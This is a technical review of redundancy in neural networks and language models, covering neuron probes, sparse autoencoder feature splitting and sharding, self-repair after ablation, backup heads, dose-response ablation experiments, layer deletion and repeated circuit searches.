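When k exceeded about 20% of the layer's neurons, a probe using k random neurons did nearly as well as one using the layer's k strongest principal components. This suggests that the main directions of variation are spread over all the neurons, so almost any large enough sample captures them. Redundancy decreased when the researchers trained ResNet50 with a narrower final layer. With only 8 neurons in that layer, the probe needed almost all of them.

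Dropout, which in theory encourages networks to duplicate information, made almost no difference to redundancy at strengths from 0.1 to 0.8, so it can't be the main reason these networks are redundant. A penalty that pushes neurons to be uncorrelated also had almost no effect.

The 90% threshold also does not show which classes lose accuracy. When Nanda and colleagues discarded neurons, accuracy fell mainly in a few classes rather than evenly across all of them. A layer can therefore be redundant on average even if its information about some classes is not duplicated. This matters for localisation because researchers usually want to find one particular concept.

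In *Coarse-Graining Hidden Representations*, Mele, Castagna and colleagues (2026) selected subsets of neurons that predicted better than random subsets of the same size. They chose the neurons without using labels, by reducing each activation to its sign and looking for the subset that best kept different patterns of activity distinguishable. The chosen neurons did better both on images of handwritten digits and on an artificial task, especially when the subsets were small. The networks were small, with 30 hidden neurons for the artificial task, but the result suggests that some neurons are harder to replace than others even in a redundant layer.

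### Measurements on newer language models

Work on language models since 2025 has again found much redundancy, mostly by counting dimensions. *Measuring Intrinsic Dimension of Token Embeddings* (2025) examines the vectors that represent tokens at the input of Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. The intrinsic dimension of a set of points is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point within it. For these vectors, it was 90% to 98% smaller than the number of dimensions, and the gap stayed at about 98% in models with 410 million parameters or more. A 98% gap would mean an intrinsic dimension of about 20 for vectors of 1,000 numbers.

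A low intrinsic dimension shows that the vectors are constrained, but it does not mean that 980 of the numbers are spare. A network that reads the vectors with linear maps may still need most of the coordinates. For example, a spiral wound through a room has an intrinsic dimension of one, because a single number gives a point's position along it, but drawing the spiral correctly still requires all three spatial coordinates.

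Truncating the vectors is a more direct test. Researchers have tried this on text embeddings, which are single vectors that summarise a passage and often come from adapted language models. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) reports that two such models, gte-Qwen2 and SFR-2, lost very little classification accuracy with only 8 dimensions, or 0.2% of the original number. E5-large, an older type of model, lost about 13 points even with 128 dimensions. Truncation hurt document search more than classification, which again suggests that coarse distinctions are more widely duplicated than fine ones.

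Random removal gives less dramatic results. *When Is 0.1% Enough?* (2026) cites Takeshita and colleagues' finding that randomly removing up to half of the dimensions only slightly harms search and classification. *Few Dimensions are Enough* (2025) reports that BERT maintains its performance with most dimensions removed when it is fine-tuned on a well-chosen few. Because this method retrains the model, the remaining dimensions may take on information they did not carry before.

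Neighbouring layers remain similar in newer models. *Hyperdimensional Probe* (2025) compares layers 32 to 64 of the language model OLMo-2 over 100,000 inputs. Three or four shared patterns account for most of what these layers contain, and the strongest has a normalised weight of 0.65. The residual stream would produce much of this similarity, because each layer adds its output to the sum of earlier outputs. The calculation also doesn't subtract the average activation, so a constant component in every layer would raise the figure without carrying any information about the input.

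Together, these measurements make it likely that broad properties of a text can be read from many parts of a modern language model. They don't measure the redundancy of such models as a whole, because they mostly cover input vectors, output summaries or entire layers. None of them shows how many places in a model hold a particular fact.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Duplicated information is hard to measure with polysemantic neurons, so researchers often use the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder instead. A typical dictionary for GPT-2 small has 32,768 entries for activation vectors of 768 numbers.

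Let φ(x) be the model's activation vector at some layer for input x. The autoencoder first computes how strongly each entry i fires:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ · (φ(x) − b) + cᵢ)

It then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum:

φ̂(x) = b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + fₘ(x)dₘ

The encoder vector wᵢ and the offset cᵢ determine when entry i fires. When it does, it contributes along the decoder direction dᵢ. The offset b is the same for all inputs. Training adjusts all of these to make φ̂(x) close to φ(x) while keeping few entries active. The standard version adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the fᵢ. Another version, TopK, keeps only the k strongest entries and sets the others to zero.

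Ideally, dictionary entries and concepts would correspond one to one. Neither the reconstruction error nor the sparsity penalty directly enforces this, and a dictionary can score well on both without achieving it.

### One concept in several entries

In feature splitting, a concept that has one entry in a small dictionary has several narrower entries in a large one. For example, separate entries for red, blue and green might replace a single entry for colours. This helps the autoencoder because a specific entry reproduces its own cases more accurately than a general one, with the same number of active entries. The split is not an error, but it leaves the concept of colour without its own entry.

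Absorption is harder to notice. A general entry stops firing on some of its cases because a more specific entry represents them instead. The sparsity penalty encourages this. Suppose a model represents "animal" and "dog" as directions a and d of length 1 at right angles to each other, so its activation for a dog is a + d. With a separate entry for each direction, both fire with strength 1 and the penalty is proportional to 2. A single entry with direction (a + d)/√2 and strength √2 reconstructs the same vector, with a penalty proportional to about 1.41. The dictionary with the lower penalty therefore has an "animal" entry that fires on cats and horses but not on dogs. If a researcher ablates that entry to remove the concept of animals, the concept remains wherever the "dog" entry fires.

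Exact duplicates in the encoder are less likely. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, point out that two entries with the same encoder vector would always fire together. The autoencoder could merge them into one entry whose decoder direction is the sum of the two, which would give the same reconstruction with fewer active entries. Merging has no such benefit when two entries share a decoder direction but fire on different inputs, a pattern Zhang and Wang call feature sharding. For example, one entry might represent colour in one kind of sentence and another in a different kind, so that neither represents colour in general.

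The features a dictionary contains also depend on chance. According to Zhang and Wang, Paulo and Belrose found that dictionaries trained from different random seeds shared only 30% of their features, and Leask and colleagues found evidence against the idea that sparse autoencoders recover a unique, complete set of indivisible features.

### Measuring hidden redundancy in dictionaries

Zhang and Wang propose five conditions for a good dictionary. Its entries should not duplicate each other, they should cover all the concepts at that layer, and each should stand for a single concept. Every entry should fire on some input, and only a few should fire on any one input. Standard checks handle coverage, entries that never fire, and sparsity well enough, but for duplication and single meanings they usually average over all entries with equal weight.

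This average can be misleading because some entries are far more active than others. Zhang and Wang measured an entry's dominance as its share of the total activation on an input, averaged over inputs. In a typical dictionary with thousands of entries, the 10 that fired most often supplied 7.8% of the activation. Zhang and Wang evaluated more than 600 autoencoders, mainly on models with 70 million to 2.7 billion parameters, and sorted each dictionary's entries into four groups by dominance.

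To find duplicates, the researchers measured the cosine between decoder directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. They linked any two dictionary entries whose directions had a cosine above 0.7. In the median dictionary, entries in the most dominant quarter had 1.64 times as many links as the average active entry. The dominant quarter had more than its share of links in 71.5% of the dictionaries.

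A cosine of 0.7 is a loose standard for duplication because it corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees. Entries that differ this much may represent related concepts rather than the same one. Zhang and Wang checked their measure by comparing written explanations of the entries. Pairs with more similar directions tended to have more similar explanations, but the rank correlation was only 0.42. They repeated the analysis with thresholds up to 0.9. The finding that duplicates concentrate among dominant entries is therefore better supported than any particular count of duplicates.

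To test whether entries had single meanings, they had one language model write an explanation of each entry from texts on which the entry fired strongly. A second model, given only this explanation and three new texts, had to rank the texts by how strongly the entry fired on them. It got the whole order right 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of entries and 64.1% for the rest, compared with 16.7% for guessing. The difference between the two groups is small, and it was not statistically significant for two of the seven types of autoencoder.

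The clearest evidence for sharding comes from one pair of entries in a dictionary of about 65,000 for Pythia-160M. One fired on "the" and the other on possessives such as "whose". Their decoder directions had a cosine similarity of 0.74, but their encoder vectors only 0.21. The entries fired 316 and 57 times in the sample, but only 7 times together. Zhang and Wang added each decoder direction to the model's activations at places where neither entry was active. Both additions raised the logit of the word "aim", by 0.56 and 0.61 on average. The overall changes they caused had a cosine similarity of 0.94.

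Such a dictionary poses a different problem from an OR gate. Usually only one of the two entries fires on any one input, so ablating that entry removes its contribution there. But a researcher who finds the entry on one set of texts may wrongly assume that switching it off removes the concept everywhere. It isn't clear how often two entries divide a concept this cleanly. Among pairs with similar decoder directions, 21.5% fired in largely separate places. In another 15.3%, one entry fired mostly where the other did, a pattern that absorption can produce. The remaining pairs, about 63%, fitted neither description.

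### Whether the duplicates belong to the model

Dictionaries trained from different seeds describe the same activations of the same model, so any difference between them comes from the dictionary method. If they share only 30% of their features, most entries can't be taken as natural parts of the model. Absorption is also largely a product of the method, because it lowers the sparsity penalty whenever a general concept and a specific one occur together.

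A sparse autoencoder can also hide duplicates in the model, because it reads the activations at only one point in the network. If two attention heads add the same vector to the residual stream, the autoencoder receives only their sum and needs just one entry for it. The number of entries for a concept is therefore a poor measure of how many components carry it, especially since one component may also correspond to several entries.

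Some duplicates may still reflect something in the model. In the Pythia-160M example, the model might use different neurons to detect "the" and possessives, then write nearly the same direction in both cases. Tracing where the direction comes from in each context would test this. Checking whether the same pairs appear in dictionaries trained from other seeds would also help, since an accident of training is unlikely to recur.

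Experiments on artificial data can partly show what the tool does by itself. Zhang and Wang trained 210 autoencoders on data built from known concepts. The dominant entries were again less likely to fire within a single concept, even though no language model was involved. The tool can therefore mix concepts by itself, but they did not test for duplicates. Another way to check the tool's own effects is to train autoencoders on networks with random weights.

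At present, duplicate dictionary entries are better evidence about sparse autoencoders than about redundancy in language models. They still matter for localisation, because anyone who uses a dictionary to search for a concept has to find all the entries that share it.

### Information that is readable but not used

A probe can succeed on information that the network ignores, because the probe is a new classifier with its own weights. *Many Perception Tasks are Highly Redundant Functions of their Input Data*, by Ramesh, Bisulco and colleagues (2024), gives a reason to expect this to happen often. They filtered images so that only one part of the information remained, such as a narrow band of fine detail, and trained a new network on each part. On ImageNet, a network reached 65% accuracy using a band in which people could no longer recognise the pictures. Networks could also make good predictions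 from random selections of the image information.

Yet when the researchers trained networks on complete images and tested them on filtered ones, they concluded that the networks relied mainly on the components in which images vary most, even though the label could be read from almost any part of the input.

The same work suggests that redundancy in activations can also come from the input. If many parts of the input carry information about the label, neurons that respond to different parts will each carry some of that information, even if training never favours duplication. This may be why dropout had so little effect on the results of Nanda and colleagues, though they didn't test this explanation.

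The four neuron studies differ in how much they show about whether the network uses the neurons. Casper and colleagues, when counting prunable units, and Doimo and colleagues, when testing clones, removed neurons and left all the weights unchanged, so their results show that the existing network could work without those neurons. Dalvi and colleagues and Nanda and colleagues trained new probes on the neurons that remained. A new probe might succeed on 10% of the neurons even if the network's own output layer depends on the discarded 90% and would fail without them. Such a result shows that the information is present in several places, but the network may not use some or all of them.

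A linear probe's failure doesn't prove that the information is absent, because it may be stored in a form that later layers can decode but a linear classifier can't.

Researchers have to intervene on a model to find out which of the neurons or features carrying the same information it uses. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers. They estimated each MLP neuron's influence on the next token on ten million prompts by multiplying the neuron's activation by the gradient of the prediction. They then grouped neurons that were repeatedly influential on the same prompts and tested the groups by ablating them.

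One group of six neurons, each in a different layer, makes the model more likely to predict a word that begins with a vowel after "an". Shilov and colleagues measured changes in the model's predictions by KL divergence, which is zero if nothing changes. Ablating all six neurons gave a median of 4.99. They then kept these six, along with four others that are influential on many kinds of prompt, and ablated the rest of the 86,016 MLP neurons in those layers. This gave a median of only 0.053, though the attention heads and the other 26 layers remained intact in both experiments.

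Removing any one of the six barely affected the prediction, but removing several together began to disrupt it. Shilov and colleagues call this redundant voting.

Their search probably misses some redundancy of this kind because it starts from gradients and, like EAP, can overlook the senders of an OR gate. The groups it found explain at least one layer's contribution on 10.3% of new prompts.

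## Removing components and watching what compensates

Removing any one of the six neurons that Shilov and colleagues found had little effect because the other five still worked. An ablation can also have little effect because later components compensate for it. Removing an earlier component changes the input to later ones, so their outputs change too. These changes often restore part of the lost performance, which researchers call self-repair.

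Self-repair, in which removing a component changes the output little, has more than one possible cause. A spare copy may take over the component's work, or a later component that had been counteracting it may have less to counteract. Self-repair therefore does not by itself show that the network contains spare copies. Early experiments established that self-repair happens, and more recent ones have investigated its causes.

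### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

Researchers first noticed self-repair through the eight backup name movers of the IOI circuit. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how these heads respond when the three name movers are ablated. On their prompts, the ablation lowered the average logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29. The direct effect of the eight backups, which is what their outputs add to the logits apart from any influence on later components, rose from 0.57 to 1.68.

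To check that this rise mattered, Gong and colleagues ablated the name movers again while holding the backups' outputs at their values from the intact model. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57. Ablating the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the total from ablating each group separately. The backups' contribution grew gradually as the researchers removed more of the name movers.

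These results suggest a way to search for backups. Gong and colleagues ablate each candidate head twice, once in the intact model and once after removing a set of primary heads, and rank the candidates by how much their effect grows. A randomly chosen backup outranked a randomly chosen non-backup head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, so the backups respond specifically to the loss of the name movers.

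The search tests candidates one at a time, so the computation it needs grows only in proportion to their number. But researchers must already know which primary heads to remove. The search is also less reliable outside this well-studied example. In twelve further tests, its rankings agreed only weakly with a separate measure of how much repair each head provided (average rank correlation of about 0.12).

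### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar behaviour in Chinchilla 7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They used prompts that required factual knowledge, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", which the model should complete with "baseball".

They measured each layer's importance by its direct effect on the logit of the model's preferred answer and by its total effect, which is the change in that logit when they replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts. In most layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, because replacing a layer's output removes its direct effect and may also disrupt later layers.

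To find out why, McGrath and colleagues compared every layer's direct effect before and after an ablation. In one example, when they ablated the attention part of layer 18, the direct effect of the attention part of layer 20 rose substantially, while those of the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this compensation the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grows new heads when it loses one. The compensation was incomplete on average.

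Some late MLP layers also lowered the logit of the preferred answer less after the ablation than they had in the intact model. The output therefore recovered partly because of this change and partly because another layer contributed more to that logit.

The model was trained without dropout, so self-repair doesn't depend on dropout. McGrath and colleagues call their individual examples largely anecdotal, but the gap between direct and total effects appeared across their whole set of prompts.

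### Measuring self-repair on ordinary text

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) tested whether the effect extends beyond special prompts and entire layers. They ablated single attention heads in several families of models, including Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama, and used ordinary text from training data. They define

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the change in the correct token's logit and ΔDE is the change in the ablated head's direct effect.

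Suppose a head has a direct effect of 2.0, and ablating it removes all of this, so ΔDE = −2.0. If nothing else changed, the logit would fall by 2.0. If it falls by only 0.8, then

self-repair = −0.8 − (−2.0) = 1.2.

Changes elsewhere in the model have made up for 60% of the head's direct effect. The formula gives the size of this compensation but not its source.

Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in many heads in later layers. The repair was usually partial, so ablating a head still had a small but noticeable effect on average. Even for the same head, the amount of repair varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens almost none occurred, while on others it exceeded the head's original direct effect and the model did better without the head. They concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single clear explanation.

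### Repair from normalisation

Some self-repair comes from normalisation and requires no response from any later head or neuron. Before computing the logits, a transformer divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's length. A head that helps predict the next token often writes in the same direction as other components, so removing its output makes the stream shorter. The model then divides by a smaller number, which enlarges everything that remains.

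If the ablated head is in the last layer and nothing else responds, the change in the logit is

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE.

Suppose the original logit is 14, the direct effect is again 2.0, and S/S′ is 1.05. The first term is 0.05 × 14 = 0.7 and the second is 1.05 × (−2.0) = −2.1. The logit falls by 1.4 instead of 2.0, so normalisation alone has repaired 0.6 of the drop.

Rushing and Nanda replaced the output of one attention head in Pythia-160M on the tokens where its direct effect was largest. The norm of the residual stream fell on about 91% of these tokens when they substituted the head's output from other text, on 99% when they used its average output, and on all of them when they used zero. For another head, replacing the output with zero sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though the head had been helping to predict that token.

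Rushing and Nanda found that, across many layers, normalisation made up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, after they limited the figure for each token to between 0% and 100%. They also describe normalisation as accounting for up to about 30% of self-repair, which is a different quantity. In the example above with 1.2 of repair, 30% of the direct effect is 0.6, or half the repair, while 30% of the repair is 0.36. Rushing and Nanda advise treating the 30% figure as a rough guide.

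### Neurons that stop erasing

A second source of repair is erasure, in which a later component partly cancels what an earlier one wrote. If a head adds 2.0 to a logit and a later neuron subtracts 1.2 in response, their net effect is to add 0.8. Ablating the head also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.8. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure.

A few neurons often provided much of the repair within an MLP layer. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, the neuron that responded most to the ablation of one head made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. The neurons involved varied with the text. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten that compensated most on more than 16% of the tokens examined. Many other neurons changed slightly in opposite directions, so their effects largely cancelled.

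Neither normalisation nor anti-erasure requires a spare copy. Rushing and Nanda also propose the iterative inference hypothesis, which is closer to real backup. On this view, the residual stream holds a prediction of the next token, and each layer refines it. If one head doesn't copy a name that should come next, a later head with the same ability still receives the signal that copying is required, and copies the name instead.

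The backup name movers fit this account. They move names on some ordinary text even without ablation. They also start doing so on IOI sentences if researchers feed them the residual stream that the earlier name movers normally receive. But the hypothesis can't cover every head, since previous-token and induction heads don't seem to undergo self-repair, an observation Rushing and Nanda describe as anecdotal.

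### Telling a spare copy from released opposition

The example with a direct effect of 2.0 fits two different models. In one, a later component contributes nothing until the head is removed, then adds 1.2 to the correct token's logit. In the other, the later component normally subtracts 1.2 from that logit and stops when the head is removed. The table gives the logit in each model, assuming all other contributions stay fixed.

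| Intervention | Spare copy | Standing opposition |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Remove the head | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Remove only the later component | 5.0 | 6.2 |
| Remove both | 3.0 | 4.2 |
| Remove the head and freeze the later component at its original output | 3.0 | 3.0 |

Freezing the later component confirms that its response matters, but gives the same result in both models. Removing the component distinguishes the models, whether the head is still intact or has already been removed. If the head has already been removed, removing the later component causes a further drop of 1.2 if it is a spare copy and no further drop if it was only opposing the head.

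The backup name movers do not fit either column exactly. Their combined direct effect was already positive before the ablation, at 0.57, so they were supporting the correct name rather than staying silent or directly opposing it. This effect increased when the name movers were removed.

### Treating every ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (October 2026) that self-repair does have a single explanation. They claim that the components that seem to compensate already respond to the earlier component in the intact model, and that an ablation merely changes the strength of the signal they respond to. If so, removing a component is too crude a test, because it compares only two signal strengths and can't distinguish a component that switches on from one that changes gradually.

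They therefore varied the signal in steps. Their main task was to judge statements true or false, using pairs that differed only in the fact asserted. Suppose a neuron that helps the model reach its verdict has an activation of 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one. The midpoint, 4, carries no information about which statement the model is reading. For the true statement, they would set the activation to

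4 + 2λ

where λ is the dose. At λ = 1 the neuron has its normal activation, at λ = 0 it is at the midpoint, and at λ = −1 it has the activation that belongs to the false statement. In general, the activation is m − λΔ/2, where m is the midpoint and Δ is the activation on the other statement minus the activation on the current one.

Any ablation that sets the neuron to a fixed value v corresponds to λ = 2(m − v)/Δ on this scale. Zero ablation gives λ = −2 in the example, so it does more than remove the neuron's information and pushes the neuron further towards "false" than an actual false statement would. If the neuron's average activation is 4, mean ablation gives λ = 0 for this pair, but λ = −5 for a pair with activations of 5.2 and 4.8. Researchers who use one ablation method throughout may therefore intervene at very different strengths on different prompts, as measured by λ.

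### The law E = own + γλ

Ahmad and colleagues tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. In each model they found a core of one or two neurons that accounted for 53% to 57% of the total effect on the verdict. They then measured how later directions responded to doses applied to this core. Most of these directions were single neurons, and the rest were channels of attention heads and combinations of weights.

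At each dose, they replaced a later direction's activation with its value on the other statement of the pair, which they ran at the same dose. The contribution E is the amount by which this reduced the model's preference for the correct verdict. A positive E means the direction supported the verdict, and a negative E means it opposed it. Between λ = −1 and λ = 1, they propose that

E = own + γλ.

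The slope γ is how much the contribution changes per unit of the core's signal, and "own" is the contribution when that signal is absent. "Own" can differ between true and false statements, but γ is the same for both.

One neuron in Gemma has γ = −0.727 and, for true statements, own = −0.332. The fitted line gives a contribution of −1.06 in the intact model, −0.33 at λ = 0 and +0.40 at λ = −1. The neuron normally pushes against the correct verdict, and it pushes less as the core's signal weakens. Someone who only compared the model before and after an ablation might conclude that the neuron had been recruited to repair the damage.

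Ahmad and colleagues call a direction with a negative slope a counterweight and one with a positive slope a relay. A relay contributes less as the core's signal weakens. Of the 81 later directions they tested, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, including 52 counterweights and 16 relays.

They also applied the method to the IOI circuit, using two of the three name movers as the core. The doses could affect ten heads in later layers, and seven followed the law. All seven were counterweights, including five backup name movers. The steepest slope, −0.886, belonged to a negative name mover that other researchers already knew to suppress whatever token the model is about to predict. The five backups had slopes from −0.018 to −0.127.

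An eighth head, the other negative name mover, had a curved response. It received much of the core's influence through the first negative name mover, and when Ahmad and colleagues also controlled that first head, the eighth head's response became nearly straight.

### What the dose experiments leave open

The evidence is stronger for a gradual response than for a straight line. The figure of 68 out of 81 counts directions with a reliable slope, regardless of how well a line fits them. On doses that Ahmad and colleagues had not used for fitting, the lines explained 65% to 91% of the variation, depending on the model. But interpolating between neighbouring measurements predicted the responses at these doses better, with about a quarter of the lines' squared error after adjusting for measurement noise. Beyond λ = −1, the responses level off and the law no longer holds.

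That limit matters because ordinary ablations often give doses outside the range. Mean ablation did so for 40% of prompt pairs when applied to one of the two name movers, and for 8% when applied to the other.

Each measurement averages over hundreds of prompt pairs, which could also hide sudden changes. If a component switched on abruptly at a different dose for each pair, the average would still rise smoothly. Fitting the responses on individual prompts would help rule this out.

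A head can have a negative slope without opposing the correct answer. Suppose a head contributes 0.5 in the intact model and 1.0 when the core's signal is gone. Its slope is −0.5, so it counts as a counterweight, although it supports the correct answer throughout. The backup name movers may be heads of this kind, since they had positive direct effects in the experiments by Gong and colleagues. For these heads, the dose experiments support the claim that the response was already present in the intact model, but they don't show that the heads were opposing the answer or that they can't serve as spares.

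Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response that Ahmad and colleagues checked, far less than the share Rushing and Nanda reported. Both results can be right, because replacing a neuron's activation with its activation for the opposite verdict doesn't necessarily reduce the residual stream's norm, whereas removing a head's output usually does.

The evidence is narrow. Ahmad and colleagues studied one main task at a single answer position and chose directions linked to words about truth and falsity, so 52 to 16 is not an estimate of how common counterweights are in general. The IOI test adds ten heads in one small model. The experiments also don't explain why training would produce components that oppose one another.

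### Less repair in larger models

In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) ablated the heads that retrieve the correct name in IOI sentences. They then measured how much of the self-repair came from each of three sources: the weakening of known suppression heads, the net change in all other heads and MLP layers, and normalisation.

In GPT-2 XL, ablating the ten most important retrieval heads produced 0.97 logits of repair. About a third of this (0.32) came from weaker suppression by the known suppression heads. Other components supplied 0.51, which leaves about 0.14 for normalisation. The 0.51 includes the effect of any MLP neurons that stopped erasing, so it cannot all be attributed to backup components.

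The balance changed with model size. Gupta and colleagues compared six Pythia models after ablations that removed roughly 0.8 logits of direct effect from each. The last column gives the loss when they also prevented the main backup heads from responding.

| Model | Direct effect removed | Loss at the output | Loss with backups frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | −0.13 |
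| Pythia-1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.35 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 |

A negative loss means that the model favoured the correct name slightly more after the ablation. The three smaller models compensated fully for the ablation, while in the three larger ones more than half of the damage reached the output. Backup heads still compensated in the larger models, since freezing them increased the loss, but other changes may have cancelled much of their effect.

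One reason for the difference is that the larger models had less suppression to release. Suppression heads removed about 1.1 logits in the intact 410M model, or 25% of its logit difference, but only 0.2 logits, or 5%, in the 12B model. Gupta and colleagues suggest that small models first overshoot the answer and then correct it, while large models need less correction. They found that overshoot and suppression developed roughly together during training, but did not test whether one causes the other.

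For this task, ablating a head underestimates its direct effect more in small models than in large ones. Much of what researchers know about self-repair comes from GPT-2 small, so the problem may look worse than it is in larger models. But the comparison covers only IOI sentences, and other behaviours may scale differently.

### Removing several features at once

If two parts can replace each other, removing both should do more damage than expected from removing each one separately. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, tested combined removals in Geneformer, a transformer that takes genes as tokens and was trained on records of gene activity in about 100 million cells. The experiment ablated sparse autoencoder features linked to biological pathways, such as those for cell division or metabolism, and measured the effects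 on features in a later layer.

For three features A, B and C, Kendiukhov calculated

R = |effect of removing all three| / (|effect of A| + |effect of B| + |effect of C|).

A ratio of 1 means that the combined effect equals the sum of the separate effects. The median ratio for same-pathway pairs was 0.74 in an earlier study of 20 pairs. The average for same-pathway triples was 0.59. If removing each feature alone had an effect of 1.0, removing two would have an effect of 1.48 and removing three 1.77, so the third feature would add only about 0.3.

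Kendiukhov takes these ratios to mean that redundancy deepens as more features are involved. The features seem to have overlapping effects, but that doesn't mean they can replace one another. Among the gates that Chen and colleagues describe, only an OR gate would give a ratio above 1. Two senders give a ratio of 0.5 in an AND gate and 1 in an ADDER gate, and Geneformer's ratios fall between these values.

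The design of the experiment suggests a different explanation. Each triple contained one feature from each of layers 0, 5 and 11. If these features formed a chain, with each depending on the one before, removing any of them would break the same chain, so the effects would overlap. Such dependence would make the features less replaceable.

Backups make the combined effect larger than the sum of the individual effects, but this occurred in only 7 of 5,000 measurements, although the experiment covered just eight triples. The one triple that mixed two pathways had a ratio of 0.56, so the overlap may not depend on a shared pathway. By contrast, the name movers and their backups in GPT-2 small had a combined effect of 1.9 times the sum, as expected if the backups can take over.

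### Deleting whole layers

Each layer of a transformer adds to the residual stream, so researchers can delete a layer and pass the stream directly to the next one. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov and colleagues (2024) deleted blocks of neighbouring layers from openly available language models, choosing blocks whose input and output were most similar. They then trained low-rank adapters, which are small sets of added weights, to repair the damage. Scores on question-answering tests changed little until they had removed a large fraction of the layers, up to half in some models.

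This is weak evidence that the original model held spare copies, because the adapters may have learned to do some of the deleted layers' work during the additional training. Lad and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, avoided this problem by deleting single layers or swapping neighbouring ones without retraining. The models kept 72% to 95% of their original accuracy in predicting the next token. Deleting middle layers usually did little harm, while changes to the first and last layers did much more.

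A layer that seems dispensable in these tests may not have a duplicate, because its contribution may be too small to affect the results much. Test scores can also fail to reflect damage to particular abilities. Gupta and colleagues disabled half of the attention heads in models of different sizes. When these included many of the heads that retrieve names, the rest of the network still offset some of the damage, but less of it in larger models. Disabling the same share of heads in two models can therefore damage the same ability to quite different degrees.

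### Interpreting a weak ablation effect

When an ablation barely changes the output, researchers can conclude that the network doesn't need the component for the inputs they tested, given the replacement they used and with everything else in place. This may be enough for someone who wants a smaller network for the same task. But the component may still have had a large direct effect on the output, with the rest of the network compensating when it was removed.

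Researchers can detect compensation by comparing a component's direct effect on the output with how much the output changes when they ablate it, at least for components that write directly to the answer. Repeating the ablation with the normalisation factor held fixed shows how much of the compensation comes from rescaling. To test whether the rest comes from spare copies, researchers have to ablate the later components as well, both in the intact model and after removing the first component. Varying the first component's signal in steps can then show whether the later components already responded to it before the ablation.

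Many studies don't need this much detail. Rushing and Nanda point out that a search for a circuit only has to separate important components from unimportant ones, and that a few components usually matter far more than the rest. A head that loses 60% of its apparent effect to self-repair may still stand out. The components most at risk of being missed are those near the cutoff and those whose loss the network fully compensates for. A search based on single ablations will leave out the second group.

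## Searching more than once for the circuit behind one behaviour

Researchers usually run a circuit search once and call the result the circuit for the task. If a network can do the task in several ways, a second search may return a different set of edges that works equally well. Searching repeatedly is therefore a test for redundancy, as long as researchers can tell whether the results differ because the network has several ways to do the task or only because of chance variation in the search.

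### How the searches work

ACDC's greedy search drops each edge whose removal raises the KL divergence from the full model's output by less than a threshold τ. These small increases add up over thousands of removals. In Pythia-1.4b, Bayat Makou and colleagues used a τ of about 0.0006 and removed about 78,500 of the 80,581 edges, which left a circuit with a divergence of 0.50.

EAP's gradient estimate for an edge from component u to component v is

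score = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∇L

where zᵤ is u's output on the clean prompt, z′ᵤ is its output on the corrupted prompt, and ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to v's input. This would be the exact effect of corrupting the edge if the loss changed in a straight line, but it fails for a saturated receiver such as the OR gate.

EAP-IG (EAP with integrated gradients) averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted and the clean activations. In the OR gate, with output 1 − ReLU(1 − x), x is 2 on the clean prompt, where the slope is zero. If both senders move together from 0 to 1, x runs from 0 to 2. The slope is 1 over the first half of that range and 0 over the second, so it averages ½, and each sender scores ½. An AND gate has the same slopes in the opposite order, so its senders get the same scores. EAP-IG can therefore find both senders of either gate, but its scores don't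 distinguish the two gates.

EdgePruning learns its mask while the model's weights stay fixed. Each edge has an adjustable number l, and the search keeps the edge with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˡ). An edge with l = 0 is present in half of the training steps, and one with l = 3 in about 95%. DiscoGP works the same way but sets every excluded edge to zero. Its loss favours circuits that can do the task, are small, and leave the model unable to do the task when removed.

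### A penalty on reusing edges

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen and colleagues (a different team from the one that studied AND and OR gates) added a fourth term to DiscoGP's loss. After a first search has found a circuit R, the second search minimises

L = L_fidelity + λₛL_sparsity + λ_cL_complete + λₒL_overlap

where L_overlap is the sum of the keep-probabilities of the edges in R, divided by the number of edges in the model. Reusing an edge costs something, but the search may still do it.

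On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, this produced two circuits, A with 1,158 edges and B with 1,289. Each gave the correct name a higher probability than the other name on every prompt. The circuits shared 96 of their 2,351 distinct edges, an overlap of 4.1%. On eight other sets of prompts, mostly grammatical tests, the overlap between two accurate circuits ranged from 5.1% to 11.0%.

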